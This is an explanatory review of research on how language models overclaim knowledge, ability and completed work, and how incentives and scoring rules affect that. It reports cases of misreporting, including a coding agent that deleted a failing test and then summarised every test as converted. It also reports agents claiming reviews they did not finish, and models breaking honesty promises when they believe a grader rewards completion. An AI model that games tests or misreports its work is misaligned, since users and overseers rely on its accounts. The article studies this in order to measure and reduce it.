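# Measuring whether language models overclaim their knowledge and abilities under incentives

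## What counts as an overclaim

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, produce statements about themselves as well as about the world, such as that they know a fact, can do a task, or have finished one. People often act on these statements without checking them. Researchers have begun to measure how often the statements are false, and whether they are false more often when models are rewarded for making them.

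*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study from the research organization Transluce, describes one such statement. A coding agent, meaning a language model that can open files, edit them and run commands, was updating a set of software tests and deleted one that was failing. In its reasoning, the agent noted the deletion and added that most of the core functionality was intact. Its closing summary listed "Integration Tests Converted" with a check mark and counted 16 converted tests in the file from which it had deleted one.

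An overclaim is a statement by a model that overstates what it knows, can do or has done, whatever the cause. An underclaim is a statement that denies or understates knowledge or ability the model has.

An overclaim has to be a statement, so failing to mention a gap in the work belongs in a separate category. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents to review sets of files and classified their reports. If an agent skipped some files but claimed a complete review, they recorded an overclaim. If it skipped files and didn't mention it, they recorded an omission. They call both "misleading" but count them separately, so anyone comparing rates between studies has to check which of the two each rate measures.

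### Knowing, being able, having done

A model's claim to know something is the easiest kind to test, because the tester can follow it with a question. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) compares the share of facts tied to particular dates that models claim to know with the share they get right. GPT-5, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.2 underclaimed, getting substantially more right than they claimed to know. Two Qwen models scored near chance on facts from the whole timeline but still claimed to know those dated up to 2024. In *AwarenessBench* (2026), a broader test of self-awareness in models, the model answers a question first and then says yes or no to whether it was able to answer correctly. It does this in a separate turn, to keep the reasoning behind the answer from influencing the self-assessment.

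A model that says "I can do this" is making a prediction. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models for the probability that they would solve a programming task, and separately had them attempt it. If a model instead says "I did this", the claim is about the past, and the evidence for or against it already exists.

One standard for checking these claims is the facts, meaning the right answer or the model's measured success rate. Measurement matters because documentation can be badly wrong. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* reports that the vendor's stated knowledge cutoff for Llama-3.3-70B is ten quarters later than the cutoff suggested by the knowledge the model showed.

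Another standard is whether the model believes its statement, that is, represents it as true. Calling a statement a lie requires this standard, which is the hardest to apply because belief has to be inferred.

The last standard is the record of what the model did. For an agent, this is the transcript, the full log of its messages, its tool calls (the commands it issued) and their results. Smyth and colleagues use only this standard. Applying their criterion doesn't require guessing intent or judging whether the delivered work is good.

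The same sentence can meet one standard and fail another. If an agent opens half the files, happens to find every defect, and reports a full review, its list of defects is correct but its account of the review is false. A model that gives a wrong date it internally represents as correct fails the factual standard but passes the belief standard. In principle, a model could also do the reverse by asserting something it internally represents as false that happens to be true.

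Overclaiming differs from hallucination and sycophancy, though either can lead to it. Smyth and colleagues use "hallucination" for a statement that is false when judged against the input or knowledge of the world, whereas they judge overclaims against the agent's own log. Sycophancy is the habit of echoing a view the user has expressed. A model can also overclaim to a user who has expressed no view.

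### Error, habit or lie

The definition of an overclaim leaves out motive because the words alone rarely reveal it. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that tells a user a supplement has strong clinical evidence for treating anxiety. The model is claiming evidence it doesn't have, but the user reads the same sentence whatever the reason. The model may lack accurate information and fill the gap with something plausible, which is an honest error. It may have access to mixed or negative evidence and agree with the user anyway, a habit it learned because training rewarded agreement. Or it may have an objective, such as keeping the user engaged, that the user's false belief serves. If the model also represents the claim as false and makes it in order to be believed, the claim is a lie.

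Shi and colleagues set a demanding standard for deliberate overclaiming, which they call strategic deception. They require evidence that the system pursues an objective, that it represents misleading the recipient as a way to advance that objective, and that it chose its output for that reason. The evidence about the agent with the deleted test meets only part of this standard. The agent mentioned the deletion just before writing its summary, so it knew about it. But the transcript doesn't show why it used the check mark. It may have done so to be believed, or it may end every job with a row of check marks because such summaries scored well in training.

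A model's visible reasoning sometimes shows whether it is being deliberately deceptive. In a post on OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini, Halstead and Westover look at requests beyond a model's abilities, such as carrying out the algorithm in a piece of code exactly as written and giving the result. When a model without visible reasoning claims to have done this, the cause could be hallucination, sycophantic bias or deliberate deception. With a reasoning model, they argue, certain difficult requests frequently produce reasoning that shows an intention to deceive. There are other ways to establish what a model believes, such as probing its internal activations, but none is perfect.

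### How training pays for claims

A language model first learns to predict text. During post-training, the model then produces answers, a grader scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The grader can be a person, another model, or a program that runs tests. The score usually combines several qualities. *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, an article about an OpenAI experiment with a version of GPT-5, lists correctness, style, helpfulness, compliance and safety among them. In that experiment, OpenAI added a separate reward for a complete and accurate confession of how far the answer had met its instructions.

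Scoring of this kind can produce overclaims even if no developer wants them. Vempala (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argues that post-training penalizes abstention, where the model declines to answer and says "I don't know", as heavily as an error. If a right answer scores one point and an error or abstention scores zero, a guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right scores a tenth of a point on average, while abstaining always scores zero. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) argues that standard evaluations also reward guessing over admitting uncertainty.

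The mechanism is a little different for agents. On an easy task, an agent tends to both do the work and report it done. Smyth and colleagues point out that as tasks get longer or more tedious, the work takes more effort, but claiming to have done it remains easy. A grader that sees only the final report can't tell whether the work was done, and may even rate a candid account of partial work below a confident false one. Training also often assigns a single score to a whole run, so a false report in a high-scoring run gets reinforced along with everything else. Smyth and colleagues offer this as a possible explanation and did not test it, but they cite an account of the o3 model in which OpenAI attributes the model's false claims about its actions to graders that rewarded successful-looking attempts.

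An incentive is anything that rewards one answer more than another, and it can be stated or trained. A stated incentive is a reward or penalty described in the prompt, such as points, money or being chosen for a job. A trained incentive is a tendency the model learned because certain answers scored higher in training, and it affects the model's answers without anyone mentioning it.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested how far models follow what they believe a grader rewards. They trained two copies of the same model, each on a different set of invented documents. One set implied that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other implied the reverse. They chose this over stating the grader's preference in the prompt because a model might not believe the statement, and a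 capable model might take it for a test and do whatever it thinks the evaluator wants to see. Each copy then faced a coding job in which it could either keep an explicit promise of honesty or break it to complete the task.

With a late checkpoint of o3 (a version saved partway through training), the copy that had learned "the grader rewards completion" broke the promise 87% of the time, and the other copy 9%. With an earlier checkpoint, the rates were 40% and 24%. I would keep the other copy's rates in view as the baseline. The checkpoints came from a training run without safety training, so the rates don't describe the public version of o3, and a broken promise is not quite an overclaim.

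The late checkpoint already broke the promise at close to the 87% rate before it was shown any of the documents. It behaved by default much as if completion were rewarded, although no prompt indicated this.

When an experiment offers a model a prize, such as $100, the incentive from training is present both with and without the prize. The experiment therefore measures only the effect of adding a prize to that incentive.

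### Calibration, overconfidence and discrimination

Many tests ask for a probability instead of a yes or no, and three measures then describe how good the probabilities are.

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it succeeds, so that 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. The overconfidence gap is the model's average predicted success rate minus its actual success rate. For N tasks, where pᵢ is the model's stated probability of success on task i and yᵢ is 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, the gap is (1/N)Σpᵢ − (1/N)Σyᵢ. Discrimination is the chance that a model gives higher confidence to a task it can solve than to one it cannot. It is usually called AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), and guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5.

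Take ten tasks and three imaginary models, each of which solves five.

| Model | Confidence on the five solved | Confidence on the five failed | Average prediction | Overconfidence gap | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 85% | 90% | +40 points | 1.0 |
| B | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.5 |
| C | 20% | 80% | 50% | 0 | 0 |

The AUROC is the share of the 25 possible pairs of one solved and one failed task in which the solved task has the higher confidence, with a tie counting as half. Model A ranks the solved task higher in all 25 pairs, but it is badly overconfident, since its confidence scores predict nine successes and it gets five. Model B is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for choosing between tasks. Model C also has a gap of zero, but only because its errors cancel out, since it solves every task it rates at 20% and fails every task it rates at 80%.

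Real models look most like a milder version of A. Barkan and colleagues found that every model they tested was overconfident on 1,140 Python tasks, though most had an AUROC better than chance. A developer can partly correct such a model by discounting its confidence, but this would not correct B.

The same caution applies to yes-or-no claims. In *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, Llama-3.3-70B claimed knowledge at a rate of 0.48 and had an accuracy of 0.43, which looks like a slight overclaim. But rates this close could come from a model that mostly claims facts it knows, or from one that claims a similar number of facts but often the wrong ones. Telling these apart requires comparing claims with answers item by item.

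### What existing tests cover

Far fewer tests cover what models say about themselves than what they say about the world. In April 2026, Shi and colleagues surveyed 50 benchmarks (standard test sets) related to deception and classified each by what the model misleads about and how. All 50 test fabrication, which means producing false content, but only nine test omission. Three touch on statements that are true but misleading, such as "I can help with medical questions" from a model whose medical answers are unreliable, and none makes such statements its main subject.

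Of the 50, 21 deal with claims about the world, 13 with reports of belief and uncertainty, and seven with declared capabilities. The review is slightly inconsistent about how well this last group is covered. Its abstract calls capability self-knowledge "critically under-covered", but a table in its appendix rates coverage of declared capabilities as "Moderate". The seven entries explain most of the difference. One is a quiz of short factual questions, two concern models that deliberately underperform, and one concerns stealth and situational awareness. The other three, including the study by Barkan and colleagues, are classed as capability self-knowledge. The review describes overclaiming ability for strategic reasons as "less studied".

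The review's coverage has grown since April and now includes *AwarenessBench* and the file-review test by Smyth and colleagues. The review also proposes a reporting form for new benchmarks. Two questions on the form bear directly on overclaiming: whether the test varies the incentive to deceive, and whether it distinguishes a model that lacks knowledge from one that is dishonest about what it knows.

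### The order of a measurement

1. Define the claim (knowledge, ability or completed work) and choose the standard that will decide whether it is false.
2. Build items with a known answer. These can be questions with verified answers, tasks with an automatic check, or fake items, meaning questions about things invented for the test, a device borrowed from questionnaires on human overclaiming.
3. Set the payoff. At least two conditions should differ in the payoff and in nothing else, and the experimenter should work out beforehand which answer each one favors.
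4. Collect claims and performance separately on the same items, then compare them, counting abstentions as well as errors.
5. Establish what the model believed, if the question is whether it lied.
6. Decide what the result shows. When a reward changes nothing, the model may be honest, but it may also have disbelieved the offer, recognized the test, or already been overclaiming as much as it could. A positive control helps here: run a model known to overclaim through the same test, and see whether the test catches it.

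## Asking about things that do not exist

Fake items test whether a model has the knowledge it claims more clearly than real facts do. A model that says it knows a real fact and then gets it wrong may have known it and slipped. But nobody knows what cholarine is, because psychologists invented the word. Anyone who claims to know it has made a false claim, and the tester can tell without working out what they believed.

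### The overclaiming questionnaire

Paulhus, Harms and colleagues (2003), in *The Over-Claiming Technique*, trace the use of fake items to a 1972 consumer survey in which people rated their familiarity with things that did not exist. Their own Over-Claiming Questionnaire has 150 items in ten categories, and three of every 15 items are fake. People rate each item from 0 (never heard of it) to 6 (know it very well). Paulhus and Harms (2004), in *Measuring cognitive ability with the overclaiming technique*, print the physical sciences page, which mixes the fake items Cholarine, Ultralipid and Plates of parallax with real ones such as Photon, Nebula and Plate tectonics.

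In the first of the 2003 studies, 137 students claimed at least slight familiarity with 44% of the real items and 25% of the fake ones. People who claim more fake items often claim more real ones too, so Paulhus and colleagues used both rates, rather than the fake-item rate alone, to separate what people know from how readily they claim to know it.

### Sensitivity and criterion

The method for doing this is signal detection theory, which analyzes yes-or-no judgments made under uncertainty. It assumes that every item is familiar to some degree, that familiarity follows one bell curve for real items and another for fake ones, and that real items are more familiar on average. The respondent claims to know any item whose familiarity exceeds a threshold.

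Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the centers of the two curves in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. At zero the respondent is neutral, and the further c falls below zero, the more readily they claim. If H is the share of real items claimed and F the share of fake items claimed, then:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

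Here z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share p of the area under the curve to its left, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.9) is about 1.28. Psychologists who study overclaiming usually flip the sign of c so that a higher score means more claiming.

Suppose a model rates 100 real and 100 fake items, first with a neutral prompt and then with a prompt that offers a reward for claiming knowledge.

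| Condition | Real items claimed | Fake items claimed | z(H) | z(F) | Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral prompt | 90% | 30% | 1.282 | −0.524 | 1.81 | −0.38 |
| Reward for claiming | 96% | 50% | 1.751 | 0 | 1.75 | −0.88 |

Sensitivity barely changes, so the model tells real items from fake ones about as well as before, but the criterion drops by half a standard deviation. The reward made the model more likely to claim knowledge without changing what it knew. This interpretation holds after allowing for sampling error. If the two conditions used separate sets of items, the standard error would be about 0.34 for the change in sensitivity and 0.17 for the change in criterion. A test with only real items would have made the reward look almost harmless, because it added only six claims per hundred of them.

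Paulhus and Harms also tried a simpler pair of scores, H − F for accuracy and H + F for bias. In this example the simple accuracy score falls from 60 points to 46, which could be misread as a loss of knowledge. It falls because claims on real items started at 90% and had little room to rise. Sensitivity allows for that ceiling, but only as far as the bell-curve assumption holds, so the raw rates are worth publishing too. The formulas that use z also fail when a model claims none of the fake items, because z(0) is minus infinity. A common fix is to add half a claim to each count and one item to each total.

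### Whether people claim more when it pays

If the criterion is to reveal the effect of an incentive, it should move when people have a reason to impress. Paulhus and colleagues asked 76 students to fill in one short questionnaire honestly and then another to make the best impression they could. The students claimed more in the second, although the researchers had warned all of them that some items were fake. In a separate study of 239 students, those told on the cover sheet that some items did not exist claimed less than those told that some were very difficult. The analysis left out warned students who hadn't noticed the warning, which makes the two groups a little less comparable.

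*Liar! Liar! (when Stakes are Higher)* (Dunlop, Bourdage and colleagues, 2019) came closer to testing the effect of a reward than studies that only tell people to make a good impression. Two earlier experiments had disagreed. Both used academic items, but overclaiming tracked faking when students applied to a university and hardly did so when they applied for a job in retail. Dunlop and colleagues suspected that people exaggerate the knowledge they expect to help them get the place or job. They asked 252 people to answer once honestly and once as if applying to be an accounts clerk. When people answered as applicants, the overclaiming score rose by 0.75 standard deviations on topics relevant to the job and by 0.43 on irrelevant ones.

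Their next study used real money. People recruited online answered questions on several subjects for a research survey. Three weeks later they could apply for an unusually well-paid task, which the researchers said was for people who knew about politics. Among the 259 who went on to do the task, overclaiming on the political items was 0.38 standard deviations higher in the application than in the survey. Everyone had already seen the fake items in the survey, so some may have seemed familiar, and the researchers had reworded the lowest answer to allow for this.

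Every applicant was then "hired" and paid a dollar for each opinion they gave on a list of political proposals, one of which was nonsense. People who had overclaimed more in their applications were more likely to give an opinion on the nonsense proposal. *Detecting Applicant Faking With a Context-Specific Overclaiming Questionnaire*, a study of 123 people, also found that people overclaimed more in a mock application than in a control condition.

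So incentives moderately affect people's scores, and most when the reward depends on the knowledge in question. But people also overclaim when they have nothing to gain. *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds* (Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning, 2015) found that people who thought they knew a lot about finance claimed to know more invented financial concepts, regardless of how much they actually knew. The link was specific to the subject, so people who rated their knowledge of biology highly overclaimed in biology.

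When the researchers warned participants that some concepts were fictitious, the link between thinking oneself an expert and overclaiming did not weaken. They concluded that a wish to impress doesn't explain the link. This is compatible with the earlier study in which a warning lowered the average level of claiming, because the average can fall while people who think themselves experts still claim the most. In a final study, making people think they knew more about geography led them to claim familiarity with places that don't exist.

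A claim to know a fake item is therefore certainly false, but it may be sincere. The geography result also matters for prompt design. If the version with a reward tells the model it is an expert and the neutral version doesn't, the experimenter has changed two things at once.

### Early tests on models

Speed (2023), in *Assessing the nature of large language models*, made the first attempt to use the questionnaire on a language model. Speed gave it to GPT-3.5, hoping to measure hallucination, and dropped it after two perfect scores. The real items came from a book listing what an educated American should know, so they were easy for a model trained on a large share of the web. The model may also have seen the answers, since the sample page that Paulhus and Harms published marks its fake items with asterisks. Speed did not consider such contamination a major concern, partly because many of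 the tests used were hard to find. Either way, two perfect scores on an easy and partly public test are weak evidence of how the model would treat harder fakes.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Examining LLMs' Uncertainty Expression Towards Questions Outside Parametric Knowledge*, wrote harder questions and added answerable ones as controls. Their test set, UnknownBench, has questions about invented animals, foods and medicines, and ordinary questions with one noun swapped for an invented word. It also has false-premise questions, which assume a nonexistent relation between real things. An example would be "In what year did Einstein win his second Nobel Prize?"

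GPT-4 did best, refusing 65.1% of the unanswerable questions and 12.1% of the answerable ones. If every answer counts as a claim to know, the formulas above give a sensitivity of 1.56 and a criterion of −0.39. The smallest Llama-2 base model, trained only to predict text, refused about 7% of both kinds, for a sensitivity of 0.02. Its chat version refused 25.5% of the unanswerable questions and 10.1% of the answerable ones. Further training therefore made the model better at telling the two kinds apart, raising sensitivity to 0.62, and less likely to answer overall, moving the criterion from −1.46 to −0.97. These models are long out of date, but the calculation works for any test that reports both refusal rates.

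### PhantomBench and the invented microbes

In June 2026, Jung and Gonen published a much larger test, *PhantomBench*, with 62,411 fake terms and names made by recombining pieces of real ones. For technical terms, they replaced half the words, sometimes with a blend of two real words, turning "nuclear chemistry" into "entermolecule chemistry". For events, places and creative works, they joined a common pattern to a distinctive phrase, as in "Battle for Wagner". They counted every answer that did not abstain as a hallucination, and used another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to classify which answers abstained. On a sample of 120 answers, its classifications agreed with those of four human annotators at least as well as the annotators agreed with one another. The hallucination rate is F in the formulas.

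The result depends heavily on how the question is put. These are the rates for some of the 23 models on a subset of the invented terms:

| Model | Does it exist? | What does it mean? | When did it originate? | Where? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6% | 42% | 14% | 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3% | 33% | 12% | 16% |
| GPT-OSS 20B (low reasoning) | 4% | 55% | 55% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14% | 26% | 1% | 4% |
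| Gemma 3 12B | 33% | 87% | 69% | 85% |

Gemini 3.6 Flash, the newest model in the test, mostly recognized an invented term when asked whether it existed, but when asked what such terms meant, it explained them 42% of the time. A question about a term's meaning, date or place assumes that the term exists, and many models accept that assumption. These models were offered no reward for answering, but the change of wording still changed Gemini 3.6 Flash's result by 35 points, more than the reward changed the imaginary model's result in the worked example.

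Newer and larger models did not reliably do better. When asked what invented terms meant, Gemini 3.6 Flash hallucinated more often than Gemini 2.5 Flash, and Llama's 70-billion-parameter model hallucinated nearly twice as often as its 8-billion-parameter one. Specialist training had mixed effects. SaulLM, a legal model, hallucinated about 90% of the time on invented legal terms, compared with 64% for a general model. This resembles the human experts who overclaim in their own field. But the medical model MedGemma hallucinated less often than its general counterpart, at 47% compared with 90%.

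A model that makes up a definition only implies that it knows the term. In *Assessing LLM Knowledge Calibration for Microbial Taxonomy*, Münch, Safaei and colleagues asked models to state how much they knew. They gave 57 models 200 invented microbe names and had each model rate its knowledge as limited, intermediate or extensive. Two of the three prompts also allowed "NA", for no information. The best models claimed intermediate or extensive knowledge in at most 0.5% of cases, and the worst in about 65%.

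If "limited" also counts as an overclaim, the range becomes 0.5% to 92%. That is a harsh way to count, because "limited" was the lowest option an honest model could choose when the prompt didn't offer "NA". Münch and colleagues partly allow for this in their score, which gives three points for "NA" or a refusal, two for "limited", one for "intermediate" and none for "extensive".

The best models' near-zero rates are consistent with the low rates in PhantomBench when models are asked only whether a term exists. Models seem to do much better when asked about their knowledge than when asked for an answer, though the two tests used different items and different models. Neither test varied the payoff, so both measure how much models claim under the incentive from training alone, which is the baseline a test of rewards needs.

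### Choosing and checking the items

Using fakes that vary in plausibility lets the tester see how plausible a name must be before a model claims to know it. Münch and colleagues used 50 names from each of four recipes: pairs of English words ("Blue Apple"), pairs of Latin words ("Corpus magnum"), a real genus with an invented species ("Escherichia phantasmus"), and an invented genus with a real species ("Pseudobacterium coli"). If all the fakes are obvious, good models reject every one and the test can't rank them.

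Realistic invented terms can make overclaiming harder to identify, though. A model that claims basic knowledge of Escherichia phantasmus may be drawing on real knowledge of the genus. PhantomBench has a similar problem with "levamisole dermatitis". Levamisole is a real drug and dermatitis a real condition, so a model could work out a sensible meaning from the two words. Jung and Gonen count such an answer as an abstention if the model presents it as a guess, but a guess can be hard to distinguish from a claim of knowledge.

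A model that makes up an answer about a fake entity may still have the information needed to reject it. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) found that Gemma 2-2B, a small model, made up answers about roughly 70% of 100 fake entities. Yet a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activations separated fake entities from real ones perfectly. The fakes in the classifier test had plainly invented names, such as Norlandia, so the classifier may have been picking up on spelling. However, one component of the model also separated obscure real entities from common ones almost perfectly, which the researchers cite as evidence against that explanation.

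Tests need real items as much as fake ones, because a model that refuses every question gets a perfect score on the fakes. In PhantomBench, three of the models with the lowest hallucination rates, Llama 3.1 8B and two from the Qwen family, also tended to abstain more on common real concepts, so some of their apparent honesty is probably general caution. The controls should include real items that are obscure or sound invented, such as the questions Galeone and colleagues used about the capitals of Nauru and Vanuatu.

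The choice of controls also changes the score. Jung and Gonen compared abstention across 64 combinations of model, question type and dataset. Abstention on fake concepts correlated strongly with abstention on rare real ones (0.78) and weakly with abstention on common ones (0.31). Measured sensitivity will therefore tend to be higher when a test pairs fakes with famous names than when it pairs them with obscure ones. This makes scores from different tests hard to compare, but comparing payoffs is safe if both conditions use the same items.

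The tester must also check that the invented terms do not exist. Jung and Gonen searched for each one in a collection of 3.4 billion documents, using four capitalization patterns, and removed any with a match. Two further checks on a subset still found doubtful cases. A web search suggested that 4.6% existed, and 6.9% had close variants in real use. Removing these did not change the findings. But several models accept only 3% to 6% of the invented terms as real, so a few mislabeled items could change how those models rank.

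An answer can also go wrong in ways that a simple count misses. Some models explain something similar to the fake item without mentioning the switch. Others decline to answer and then add false details. Jung and Gonen read 64 answers that their judge had classed as abstentions and found false or invented claims about related things in 17% of them.

Jung and Gonen noticed that the consumer versions of Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude often search the web before answering, and that finding nothing helps them abstain. This is useful to users, but it means the test measures the model's searching more than its awareness of its own knowledge. The model might even find the published list of fakes. A test of claimed knowledge should therefore turn search off, or report results with and without it separately.

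Published fakes can also end up in training data. If they are labeled as fake there, as on the psychologists' sample page, a model may learn to reject those particular items and still overclaim on others. If they appear without labels, in articles or generated text that mentions them, the model may start to treat them as real. Jung and Gonen designed their method so that other researchers can generate new items from any list of real terms. A tester who generates a fresh set for each experiment and keeps it private avoids most of the problem, but has to repeat the existence check every time.

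## Scoring rules that reward or punish a guess

Fake items show how readily a model claims knowledge, but the tests described so far did not vary the payoff. To measure how a reward affects such claims, a tester needs to know which answer the payoff favors and by how much.

Most tests of language models give zero points for both a wrong answer and "I don't know", so, as with the training scores described earlier, a guess can never lower the score. This is true even on a fake item, where a guess has no chance of being right.

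### How accuracy favors the bluffer

OpenAI described the consequences in September 2025. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues revised the argument and added experiments in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). In one experiment, they gave two OpenAI models SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions. Each model took the test once with no mention of scoring, and once with an instruction to make its best guess because only right answers would earn credit. The last column below shows right answers minus wrong answers.

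| Model and instruction | Right | Wrong | No answer | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, scoring not mentioned | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56.2 |
| GPT-5-mini, scoring not mentioned | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −4.8 |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% | −59.1 |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% | −54.9 |

When the prompt didn't mention scoring, o4-mini had higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini but gave more than three times as many wrong answers. GPT-5-mini overtook o4-mini in accuracy when it was told to guess. The instruction added about six right answers and 56 wrong ones per hundred questions, so GPT-5-mini would have been wrong on most of the questions it had previously declined to answer.

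Kalai and colleagues argue that this kind of scoring leads models to keep guessing when they are unsure. The first stage of training leaves gaps in a model's knowledge, because many facts appear only once in the training text. They expect a model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after this stage if 20% of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once. Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know" instead. But developers choose data, algorithms and finished models partly by benchmark scores, and a model that abstains when unsure scores lower than an otherwise identical one that guesses.

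"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examines ten benchmarks from four popular leaderboards and finds that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses another model to grade replies to real user requests from 1 to 10. Its instructions give 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't help the user and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with factual errors, so an invented answer may still score higher than an honest refusal. Several of the ten also use language models as graders, which sometimes accept long wrong answers, slightly increasing the advantage of bluffing.

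The survey shows what popular benchmarks reward, but not that the benchmarks cause the guessing, since nobody in this work trained two copies of a model under different scoring and compared them. GPT-5-mini is a partial counterexample. It declined 63% of the questions with no mention of scoring, so its developer evidently accepted some loss of accuracy in exchange for fewer errors.

Kalai and colleagues tested one step of the argument, that scoring by accuracy discourages a known way to reduce errors. They had four models answer each question twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. This cut errors for all four but lowered accuracy by 3 to 13 percentage points, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it.

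*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) repeats the point about benchmarks but also offers a proof that every model must hallucinate on some inputs, however it is scored. OpenAI's paper had already given a counterexample, a program that answers questions using a fixed list of answers and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else. The two papers conflict less than they seem to, because the proof counts any output other than the right answer as a hallucination. It therefore treats an abstention as an error, as the benchmarks do.

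### A penalty that sets a threshold

The remedy Kalai and colleagues propose is to subtract points for wrong answers and to tell the model so. Choose a threshold t, the confidence above which the model should answer. A right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). If the model's answer has a chance p of being right, its expected score from answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

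Multiplying by 1 − t gives p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p − t. Answering therefore pays only if p is greater than t. With t at 0.75 the penalty is 3, and a model that is 60% sure expects 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 from answering. With no penalty it would expect +0.6. (OpenAI's 2025 paper prints the penalty at this threshold as 2, which is a slip, since its own formula gives 3.)

| Threshold (t) | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score from answering when 60% sure |
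|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +0.6 |
| 0.5 | 1 | +0.2 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 |

Giving t points for an abstention and nothing for an error creates the same incentive, because each scale is a linear rescaling of the other. Kalai and colleagues used this version in their main experiment because they thought it easier to understand. A model can infer when to guess almost directly from the statement "Abstaining earns 75% credit."

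Penalizing wrong answers is an old idea, used in exams such as India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues add that the prompt should state the penalty and that mainstream benchmarks should adopt this rule, since special tests for hallucination get little attention. If the prompt omits the penalty, the model has to guess how cautious to be, and a model tuned for one penalty will do badly under another.

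The rule also gives a simple test for overclaiming. If answering counts as a claim to know, as in the fake-item tests, a model with a negative total has overclaimed, because it would have scored higher by declining every question. The total is negative exactly when the share of its answers that are correct is below t.

### What models do when the penalty is stated

*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, released in January 2026, tested whether models use such a rule. Wang, Zhou and colleagues told ten models that a right answer earned 1 point, an abstention earned 0, and a wrong answer incurred a penalty, which they varied from 0.1 to 100 points. The models chose whether to answer and also stated their confidence. The questions came from Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions across many fields), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and GSM8K (school arithmetic problems).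 At each penalty, they used 128 questions from Humanity's Last Exam and 128 from GSM8K.

At a penalty of 0.1, a model should answer if its answer has more than a 9% chance of being correct. That threshold rises to 91% at a penalty of 10 and 99% at a penalty of 100. Yet the models answered almost every question across that range, and their stated confidence barely changed.

To show what this cost, Wang and colleagues divided each score by one plus the penalty. On that scale, abstaining on every question scores 0 and getting every question wrong scores close to −1 when the penalty is heavy. They also worked out what each model would have scored if it had answered only when its own stated confidence exceeded the threshold. These are results for six of the models on Humanity's Last Exam, averaged over penalties of 10 and more:

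| Model | Average stated confidence | Actual score | Score if it had followed its own confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | −0.52 | −0.17 |
| GPT-5-mini | 67% | −0.54 | −0.09 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 Thinking | 76% | −0.61 | −0.03 |
| GPT-5-nano | 51% | −0.69 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | −0.78 | −0.46 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 91% | −0.85 | −0.17 |

GPT-5-nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash had different faults. GPT-5-nano stated fairly modest confidence but did not act on it. On GPQA Diamond under heavy penalties, its decisions agreed with its stated confidence on only 0.5% of questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash's stated confidence was far too high, so it would still have lost many points if it had acted on it. On the school arithmetic, most models got nearly everything right, so they had few points to lose.

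The steady confidence is not a fault, and the paper's appendix calls it desirable, although the abstract lists it as a fault. The penalty applied to wrong answers and not to the confidence figure, so a heavier penalty gave a model no reason to change its estimate. The model should instead have changed its decision about whether to answer.

The prompt included the phrase "provide your best answer", which sounds like an instruction to answer and may explain part of the result. In a second version, Wang and colleagues added an instruction to use confidence to decide, and to abstain if it wasn't high enough. This made almost no difference, but the second version still included the request for a best answer.

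Kalai and colleagues got a more encouraging result a month later, when they tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on SimpleQA questions. They stated the credit for abstaining in the prompt, at thresholds of 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. They report that the models abstained more as the threshold rose, in all cases but one. At a penalty of 1, every model scored higher when the prompt stated the rule than when the same penalty applied but the prompt didn't mention it. Grok 4's score rose from 0.02 to 0.22 points per question, GPT-5's from 0.05 to 0.18, Claude Opus 4.5's from 0.07 to 0.14 and Gemini 3 Pro's from 0.43 to 0.46.

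But the models didn't adjust enough. At penalties of 3 and 9 all four had negative scores, which means that fewer than 75% and 90% of their answers were right. The method of answering twice did better than a single answer at every penalty once the prompt stated the rule. (With no penalty, though, it worked differently, choosing the better of the two answers and never abstaining, so that comparison doesn't show that abstaining helped accuracy.)

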